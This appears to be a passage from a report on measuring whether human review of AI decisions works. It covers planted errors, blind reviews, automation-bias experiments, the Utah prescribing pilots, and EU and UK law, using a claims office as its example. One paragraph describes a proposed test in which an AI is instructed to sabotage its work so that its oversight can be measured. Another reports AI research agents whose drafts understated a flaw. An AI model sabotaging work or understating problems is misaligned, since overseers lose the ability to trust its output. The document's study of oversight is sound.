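3. **Start from real errors.** The test team collects errors that escaped review in the past, including omissions and small discrepancies. It then recreates them in closed claims from another office, with new names, dates and claim numbers.
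4. **Try each test first.** A colleague decides the claim from the full file, to confirm that the evidence is there and has only one reasonable reading. Pădurean and colleagues did something similar by using a bug only if the code still ran and failed a test.
5. **Make sure nothing gets out.** The payment system blocks the test claims automatically, and the test team answers the telephone numbers in the file, in case a conscientious reviewer calls the plumber.
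6. **Record how the reviewer handled it.** A reviewer who rewrites the greeting hasn't caught the error. It also helps to know whether those who missed it had opened the page with the evidence.
7. **Explain and clean up.** The team soon shows the reviewer the error, then removes the test from payment totals, customer records and any data used to train the AI.

The tests use little of the reviewers' time. Fifty tests at eight minutes each would take less than seven hours in a month with 10,000 letters. Preparing convincing files will take much longer.

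### How precise a catch rate is

If the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The office can be fairly sure the rate has fallen if they caught 80% before it adopted the AI. If they catch 35 instead of 30, the interval is 56% to 81%, and the drop from 80% could be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 60% would take roughly 370 planted errors.

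The office can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors are missing from its error log. Suppose the reviewers found 40 real errors in the same month. At a catch rate of 60%, the total was about 67, so they missed about 27. The two ends of the catch rate's interval give estimates of 47 and 16. If the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones, the reviewers missed more than these estimates show.

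The office can't use one round of tests to rank its staff. With ten reviewers, each receives about five planted errors. For someone who catches three of the five, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from 23% to 88%. Even if all ten had a true catch rate of 60%, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them would catch no more than one of their five errors.

### Blind second reviews

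In a blind second review, another person decides the claim from the file without seeing the AI's letter or the first reviewer's decision. Firearms examiners in Houston do blind reviews of selected cases. In their ordinary checks, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions, which makes it easy to agree.

A second review uses real errors instead of invented ones, and its results can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the first reviewer found 12 errors in 500 letters and the second found 15, including nine that the first had found. The first reviewer therefore found nine of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9, or 20 errors. Together the reviewers found 18, so they missed about two.

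The estimate will be too low if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, for example because neither reads past page 20. Planted errors don't have this problem, because the office knows where they are. With real errors, somebody also has to decide which reviewer was right when they disagree.

### Audits of unflagged claims

Neither reviewers nor planted letters can show what happens to claims that the AI never sends to a person. In the triage example, the AI missed 30 claims that needed attention, all among the 9,700 that nobody read. To detect such misses, the office has to read a random sample of the 9,700.

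The chance that a sample of *n* claims contains none of the 30 is about

(1 − 30/9,700)ⁿ

This drops to 5% when *n* is about 970, or about 920 after accounting for the fact that the office wouldn't draw the same claim twice. Reading 970 claims at eight minutes each takes about 130 hours. If the auditors overlook one missed claim in five, they need to read about 1,200.

If such an audit finds no missed claims, the office can be 95% confident that the AI missed no more than about 30. Since staff confirmed 70 of the AI's flags, its catch rate would then be at least 70%. An audit that finds missed claims gives only a rough estimate. On average, 970 claims will contain three missed ones. If the office finds three, the total missed could plausibly be from six to 88, which puts the AI's catch rate between 44% and 92%.

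The office could spread the work over a year by adding about 80 unflagged claims a month to the ordinary queue. Reviewers shouldn't know which ones these are, because the absence of a flag might reassure them. The monthly results can be combined only while the AI and the mix of claims stay much the same. If the AI is weakest on long files, the auditors can sample those more heavily, as long as they allow for this in the estimate.

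Some offices already read a few unflagged cases, as Chohlas-Wood's simulated reviewers did. This corrects errors, but those reviewers started with the riskiest cases, so the share of errors they found would overestimate the share among all unflagged cases.

### Sessions without AI

Testing reviewers without the AI can help show whether they have lost skill or only attention. The office can randomly give each reviewer some of the test claims with an AI summary and letter, and others with only the file and a letter written by a colleague. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors with the AI and 80%, their earlier rate, without it, they still have the skill.

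This comparison takes more tests than measuring a single rate. The office needs about 80 planted errors of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 80%. The colleague's letters must also contain the same errors, or the office will be comparing easy tests with hard ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to keep skills up, so an office that follows their advice could run the test during those sessions.

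### When errors come to light

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record when people discover defects in work that AI produced, such as code or an analysis of an experiment. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record what kind of human review each received and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record each defect, its severity, and whether someone found it during the review, between the review and use, or after the output was in use. The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

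If the claims office found a growing share of its errors after payment, that would suggest its review was getting weaker, even if the total number of logged errors stayed the same. The office would also see which kind of review had missed those errors.

Recent months always look too good on this measure. By December, customers have had eleven months to complain about a letter from January, but only a few weeks to complain about one from November. The office should therefore allow the same amount of time for each month's errors to be found, for example by counting only those found within 90 days of each letter. The count still misses errors that nobody finds, so the office also needs audits or planted errors.

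Chan and colleagues consider this one of the more laborious measures they propose, and they report no results from using it. They expect people to disagree about what counts as a defect, and "review" may mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit, depending on the company. Existing checks may also catch human errors better than AI errors, which would make the AI's work seem to have fewer errors than it does. For deliberate misbehaviour, they propose a test closer to planted errors, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage its work in a test environment and counts how often its oversight detects the sabotage.

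### Gaming and surveillance

Reviewers can easily produce good numbers once they know what the office measures. They can leave a file open without reading it, or change a few words in every tenth letter. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed signals are vulnerable to it.

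Planted errors are harder to game, because a reviewer who reads every letter carefully in case it contains one is doing what the office wants. Reviewers can still get around the test if they learn to recognise the fakes, as some airport officers do, or warn one another. The office can ask reviewers afterwards whether they suspected a test, and exclude the cases where they did.

The more serious objection is that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues call it. They warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what researchers have on their screens, but recognise that employees may see it as a threat to privacy. They also note that it would miss mental effort and thinking away from the computer. Staff have reason to be wary, since the Cigna doctor Debby Day says her bosses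 pressed her over a productivity count that did not include the errors she caught.

The claims office can meet much of this objection by reporting results for the whole team and agreeing in advance not to use review times or single tests in decisions about pay. It loses little by doing so, because five planted errors per person are too few to judge anyone. But the office also has a duty to its customers. If one reviewer catches only four of 60 planted errors over a year, chance no longer plausibly explains the result, and the office would have to act. It should tell staff at the start that it might act on an individual's results in such a case.

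### Warning levels for the claims office

The levels below are examples for an office whose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors before it bought the AI. A real office would set them from its own baseline. The first warning will appear by chance about 3% of the time if the catch rate is still 80%, and about 90% of the time if the rate has dropped to 60%. Each response begins with an investigation, because every signal can have a harmless cause.

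| Signal | Warning level | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 34 or fewer out of 50 | Look at what reviewers opened in the cases they missed, then repeat the test without AI |
| Missed claims in an audit of 970 unflagged ones | Three or more | Find out what they have in common and audit more claims of that kind |
| Typical review time | Less than half the reviewer's own baseline for similar claims | Give 50 of the letters a blind second review |
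| Review time on long files | No longer than on short ones | Plant omissions in long files |
| Override rate, counting only changes of substance | Half or double the baseline | Read 50 changed letters and 50 unchanged ones |
| Letters approved without opening the file | More than 10% | Ask reviewers why, and check whether they have enough time |
| Escalations that no rule required | Less than half the baseline for two months | Read 100 claims that the AI settled alone |
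| Share of errors found after payment | Higher for two months running, at the same age | Trace which checks the errors passed |

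## How to restore human judgment, and when to remove the step

If reviewers catch too few errors, the right remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who never learned how leak claims work won't improve much with a longer deadline. The claims office can use its own tests to help decide what to try first.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors when working without the AI but miss them with it | They follow its answer | An independent first view |
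| They miss errors that only the full file reveals | The output hides the evidence | Output that is easier to verify |
| They catch more when they have more time | Too many cases | Fewer reviews or more staff |
| They miss errors even with time and without AI | Missing skill | Regular work without AI |
| They notice errors and approve anyway | Disagreeing costs them something | Authority to disagree without penalty |

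### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An independent first view is a judgment that a person records before seeing the AI's answer. For example, a claims reviewer would open the file and enter the date of the damage, the clause that applies and the sum due before seeing the AI's letter. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing step, a design that makes people think at the moment they decide. Other forcing steps delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

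*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these three steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing step |
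|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps restored a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing its answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The steps may still be useful in an office, because catching one AI mistake can prevent hundreds of repeats.

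Staff opinion is a poor guide to which steps work. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues' participants tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a trial without AI by O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), physicians believed the tool helped them, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

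*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, found no benefit from judging first. In it, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy to 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

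Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

| | AI's answer first | Doctor's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the last block | 65% | 52% |
| Reported the decline unprompted | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

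Across both groups, the doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI they were supervising in the first block. In the later blocks they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than the second group's first answers. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed. In the last block, whenever a doctor changed an answer to match the AI's, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

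The evidence that judging first does harm is weaker than the 12.5-point gap in the last block makes it look. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 doctors, and the 95% interval for the last block alone runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. A large benefit in that block looks unlikely, but the apparent harm could be due to chance. The AI also failed much faster and more completely than a hospital's AI probably would, and the doctors had no patient to examine.

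### Why the two experiments differ

The people looking at meals could see when the simulated AI was wrong, because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, which was visible on the plate. The heart-sound AI gave only one word, "normal" or "abnormal", and a doctor who replayed the recording heard the same ambiguous sound again. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another case in which forcing steps failed on a judgment that is hard to check. Three such steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

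The doctors also had a reason to give way. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the AI is right seems to be

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89%

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually switch to the AI's answer. Once the AI's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in three out of four disagreements, but cannot know that the figure is out of date. The doctors' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which fits this explanation, though the researchers call the explanation tentative.

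Seeing contrary results may not be enough to correct the belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to a treatment. Physicians kept judging the treatment more effective for those patients, even in an experiment where it worked for nobody.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing steps and found no significant differences between them, so their result doesn't precisely estimate the effect of the independent first view alone. They also kept the AI's error rate constant, while the doctors had to discover that it was changing.

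### What to do with a disagreement

An office can benefit from recording people's first answers even if those people then defer to the AI. If the doctor in the example is right 75% of the time, first answers should differ from the AI's in about 30% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate and 75% when it is always wrong. One doctor may not notice such a change over ten recordings, but someone collecting answers from 24 doctors would.

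When the AI and the first handler disagree on a claim, the claims office could send it to a second person who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. If the AI is right on 99% of claims and the first handler on 95%, they will disagree on about 6%. Getting a handler's first view on all 10,000 claims would take most of the time the AI saves, so the office might ask for one only on large claims, refusals and a random sample of the rest.

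The AI must not see the person's answer either, because its agreement then can't be counted as independent confirmation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US clinicians used a GPT-4 system that compared its diagnoses with theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% when it had already seen the clinician's list.

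These clinicians were no more accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's answer than when they answered after. They scored 82% answering before and 85% answering after, which was not a significant difference, compared with 75% using conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so the trial mainly shows what happens when following the AI is a good idea.

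### A warning attached to doubtful advice

A warning could direct attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

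The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a rating with a red, amber or green light for each case. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which faulty advice had lowered doctors' scores in the team's first trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors.

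The result is encouraging for offices that can't form a full first view of every case. But the trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell which one worked. The light also doesn't help with mistakes that the rating models share with ChatGPT, and a green light on such a mistake could make a doctor check less.

The wording of a general warning may matter too. Vicente and Matute found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that emphasising how often an AI is wrong protected people from its biases more than emphasising how often it is right. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had been told only how often the AI was right.

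### Making errors easier to see

Explanations help reviewers only if checking them is easier than redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, on finding shortest paths and correcting grammar, in which people relied on wrong suggestions least with full explanations, more with partial ones, and most with none. In both tasks, a person can check a proposed answer step by step.

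Plain-language explanations of an AI's reasoning can make laypeople less likely to catch its errors. Columbia DBMI describes research on an AI for skin conditions in which such explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern, perhaps because they could judge the reasoning.

For the claims office, a link from each statement to a page in the file is more useful than a paragraph on why the AI recommends payment. When the AI revises a letter, marking the edits lets the reviewer see at once if the sum has changed. Neither links nor marked edits would reveal the plumber's remark that Mrs Hale's summary left out. To help catch omissions, the tool could list the pages the summary did not use, and ordinary software could compare every date in the file with the policy's start date. The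 reviewer would then have a short list of things to look up.

### Human gates in AI-assisted research

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared two workflows in which teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried out complete social-science studies on four datasets. In one, the agents ran everything. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication, in that order. The person approved the question and method before seeing the main results, so an attractive result could not influence those decisions.

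Three experts reviewed the studies without knowing which version had produced each one. They found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without these controls and 16 of 100 with them. A second experiment varied the two controls separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Runs with a critical failure | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

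The title suggests a larger role for human attention than these numbers support. Averaged over the rows, the gates lowered failures by 20 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41, so their separate effect could be due to chance. Fixed code lowered failures by 30 points.

A run counted as a success if a person refused to publish it. That is reasonable for measuring escaped errors, but it means the gates worked partly by stopping bad studies rather than improving them. In one run, the agents tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation. The comparison groups had been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the method. Early drafts understated this problem, and the person at the last gate refused to approve the study.

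Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at the gates or what they looked at. An office that adds three approval buttons may not get the same result. It could still copy the order of decisions by having a handler settle which clause applies and what evidence is missing before the AI calculates a payment.

### Workload, practice and the freedom to disagree

Reviewing fewer letters can catch more errors if the office selects the letters most likely to contain them. When AI drafting doubled the claims office's work to 20,000 letters, reviewers who spent four minutes on each missed about 180 of 400 errors. If the office can identify the half of the letters that contains 80% of the errors, and reviewers spend eight minutes on each of those, they catch 256 errors and miss 144 across both halves. This catches more errors than reviewing every letter only if the selected half contains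 more than about 69% of them, so the office must keep auditing a random sample of the other half. If the selected half contains no more than that share, the office needs more reviewers or fewer claims.

According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure. This would save clinicians much of their time, but like other triage by confidence, it would let the AI's confident mistakes through.

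Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, rotating people through oversight duties, and training them to recognise fatigue. These are sensible inferences from older research on automation, but no trial has tested them. In the claims office, if 20 handlers shared a random tenth of the claims and worked on them without AI, each would get 50 practice cases a month. Juniors would need feedback on those cases, since practice alone can strengthen a bad habit.

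Reviewers will still hesitate to overrule the AI if doing so counts against them. Debby Day's account of working at Cigna suggests how reviewers who open the file can be penalized when they are judged against a target for finished cases. The claims office could stop counting letters per hour, let any reviewer hold a payment without a manager's permission, and ask for an equally short reason whether the reviewer approves or changes a letter.

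People may find it easier to contradict a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The Greek teachers who marked exercises behaved differently, so the effect may depend on expertise or on a clear duty to give one's own opinion.

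### The case for removing a review

If none of these remedies raises the catch rate enough to justify its cost, the office should consider removing the review. A check that catches nothing takes staff time and makes the people who rely on it less careful. It can also add errors, because reviewers sometimes change correct letters.

Let *q* be the share of letters with an error, *d* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* the share of correct letters that they spoil. Assuming they correct every error they catch, review reduces the number of wrong letters only if

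*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *f*

Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 letters are wrong and the reviewers catch 20% of those, so they correct ten letters. If they also introduce errors into 0.2% of the correct letters, they create about 20 new errors. At four minutes a letter, the review takes 667 hours.

Giving a person the final say can make the result less accurate than a good AI's answer alone. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The AI rarely led clinicians to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so they fell short of its accuracy mainly because they did not adopt enough of its correct answers.

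These were test cases with known answers. Average accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, so a person who lowers the average may still prevent a fatal mistake. An office needs evidence from its own cases before it removes the human reviewer.

### Conditions for removing it

Suppose the claims office considers ending human review of claims under £300 that the AI proposes to pay in full. It handles 3,000 of these a month. A person would still review any claim the AI proposes to reduce or refuse.

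The office must first measure the AI's error rate on this kind of claim by carefully auditing the full files. If audits of 300 such claims find no AI errors, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. A low rate across all claims would not be enough, since the AI might do well on broken windows and badly on leaks.

The remaining harm must also be tolerable to whoever bears it. At a 1% error rate, the office would overpay on 30 claims a month, by at most £9,000 in total. Reviewing all 3,000 claims for eight minutes each would take 400 hours and cost £10,000 at £25 an hour. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors, they would prevent at most £7,200 in overpayments. The same calculation would not justify leaving refusals unchecked, because customers would bear those errors and most customers might never appeal.

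Errors that the measurements missed do less harm when the decisions can be reversed. An overpayment of £300 does not grow, but a wrong refusal can enter the customer's record and raise later premiums. The office also needs a way to find the affected claims and undo the decisions. A low error rate is a much weaker argument for removing the person when a mistake is permanent or grows before anyone notices.

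Audits must continue after the review has ended, because the AI, the claims or the customers may change. Fraudsters could learn about the £300 limit, for example. Suppose the office audits 100 of the unreviewed claims at random each month and restores the review if it finds three or more errors. It would find that many by chance in about 8% of months if the true error rate were 1%, and in about 88% if the rate were 5%. The office must keep enough skilled handlers to do the audits and take the work back.

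It should then delete the review from its list of controls and tell the people who rely on it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that human review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

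The first stage prevents harm while the company gathers evidence. If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. If physicians overlook one error in five, these limits rise to 3.7% and 0.75%. Planting errors, or having physicians form an independent view first, would show how many errors they overlook.

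Even 500 patients may not include anyone with a rare condition that makes the usual treatment unsafe. If one patient in 1,000 has such a condition, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 has it. The short list of treatments therefore matters. A patient can stop using a cream, so most mistakes should be easier to reverse than with many other drugs, though a later review can't undo irritation or a missed diagnosis.

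The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a decline. If the share of wrong prescriptions rose to 5%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error in 64% of weeks, and a sample of 50 in 92%. An office that copied the three stages should also require good enough results before moving to the next stage, since reaching the 100th patient doesn't show that the first 99 prescriptions were right.

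Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla has permission for 12 months from the launch, and only for the services in its proposal and safety protocol. The agreement is not a state endorsement.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately helps because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence of success with another.

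Agreeing on what harm is tolerable has been harder. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the renewal pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending it. It also reports that comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions had found incidents rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are reassuring only if the clinicians caught the serious errors.

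### A formal protocol for deciding

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a more formal method, developed at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab. An organisation asks five questions about a job, in order:

1. Would automation bring a net benefit of at least 15%?
2. Would it destroy knowledge that is hard to write down?
3. Would it leave the organisation unable to cope when systems fail?
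4. Would it be costly to reverse if regulators later required a person?
5. Would it damage the trust of customers or staff?

The method scores each of the four risks from 0 to 1 and rules out full automation if any score is 0.70 or more. A job that passes all five questions still needs human supervision if the weighted average of its risks is 0.60 or more. In the examples, the method automates invoice entry but keeps people in charge of sorting incidents, because that job scores 0.82 for lost resilience.

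The protocol covers losses that Utah's patient counts leave out, such as no longer having people who could take the work back. It also assesses whole processes and gives a warning when automated steps take up at least 80% of the working time. But none of its 40 input fields records the AI's measured error rate or the share of errors that people catch. The whole-process warning also turns off if a regulator requires human involvement in even one step, so a nominal review could be enough to turn it off.

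Nobody has yet shown that the protocol leads to better decisions. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by consensus among experts at the lab, and their examples are stylised jobs. They are comparing the method with past automation decisions whose outcomes are known, but they have no results yet. They also have not measured whether two people scoring the same job would give the same answers.

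## Who must show that a human check works

When the claims office refuses a valid claim, its records show which reviewer approved the letter. That reviewer had the last chance to catch the error, but other people had largely determined how likely the reviewer was to catch it.

| | What they control | What they should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's maker | How often the tool is wrong, and how easily a user can see it | That typical users find known errors in its output |
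| The insurer | Which claims the AI handles, and who reviews them | The catch rate on its own claims |
| The manager who sets the workload | Hours, targets and what happens to slow reviewers | That the hours are enough for the number of letters |
| The reviewer who signs | What to open, question and change in the time allowed | What they checked in this case |

The insurer bears most of the burden of showing that the human check works, because it holds the records and can change everything except the tool itself. Giving the AI more independence doesn't shift that burden. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

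### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to two of the four: the maker (the "provider") and the organisation using the system (the "deployer"). RTR, an Austrian regulator, explains that providers supply the basic tools for human oversight and deployers then assign competent people to use them.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias".

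Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI critically and faulty advice still lowered their scores. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk of bias directly. They also argue that the law's focus on providers neglects causes of bias in the workplace, and propose that technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

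Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, not that it happen. A provider could show this by giving typical users realistic cases with planted errors and reporting how many of the errors they caught. A list of features, such as an override button, would show only that users can act on an error once they have noticed it.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article specifically requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But if they see the machine's proposed match first, they may all make the same mistake.

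Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support presumably includes enough time to read the file, but the article sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It requires them to have a capable person in place but does not require a measured result. Useful evidence would include training records, written authority to overrule the system, and a comparison of the reviewers' hours with their workload. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

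As adopted in 2024, Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for tracing errors in insurance, because a customer may not discover a wrong entry until the policy comes up for renewal. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's internal governance rules.

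These duties do not apply yet. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The claims office may never come under these rules, because Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but does not list household claims.

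### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the case of a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

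The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a nominal review. European regulators have issued guidance to try to prevent this. An earlier ICO blog post summarising guidance from the ICO and the EU's data protection board says reviewers must be active, must have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and should not apply recommendations routinely.

In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber in August 2026, mainly over drivers' accounts that its systems had blocked between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that they permanently deactivated some drivers whose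 ratings stayed low. The case did not test how good a human review has to be.

The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaints, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. The case shows that having no human involved can be very expensive, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone at Uber had clicked "confirm" on every suspension.

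The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to that question in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

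After SCHUFA, a bank employee's sign-off does not necessarily protect the company that supplied the credit score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications, so the relevant evidence is how much the final decision depends on the score. This evidence does not show whether the employee catches errors, since a bank could depart from the score often and be wrong each time. The same reasoning might apply to a company that supplies recommended decisions to the claims office, but the ruling concerned credit scores and leaves such cases unsettled.

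### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a nominal review does not count. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban on such decisions, with narrow exceptions, to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. Under the safeguards, people must be told about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

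Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved.

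The ICO has found that employers often fall short of this. It examined recruitment tools at more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates. But the ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that it often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In its worked example, a manager reads the applications marked green and some marked amber, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked on each one and properly reviewed the green candidates.

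The UK test requires more than a person's presence, but it covers what the reviewer does rather than how many errors they catch. A diligent reviewer can meet all the criteria and still miss most errors. Most of the programmers who missed hidden defects had made extra checks. Records of which files a reviewer opened and the reasons for each decision would help show that their involvement was meaningful, but an office still needs planted errors or blind reviews to show that the check worked.

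In an older proposal, the ICO came closer to asking for such evidence. Data Protection Report (2019) describes advice that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because routine agreement may only mean that the AI is right.

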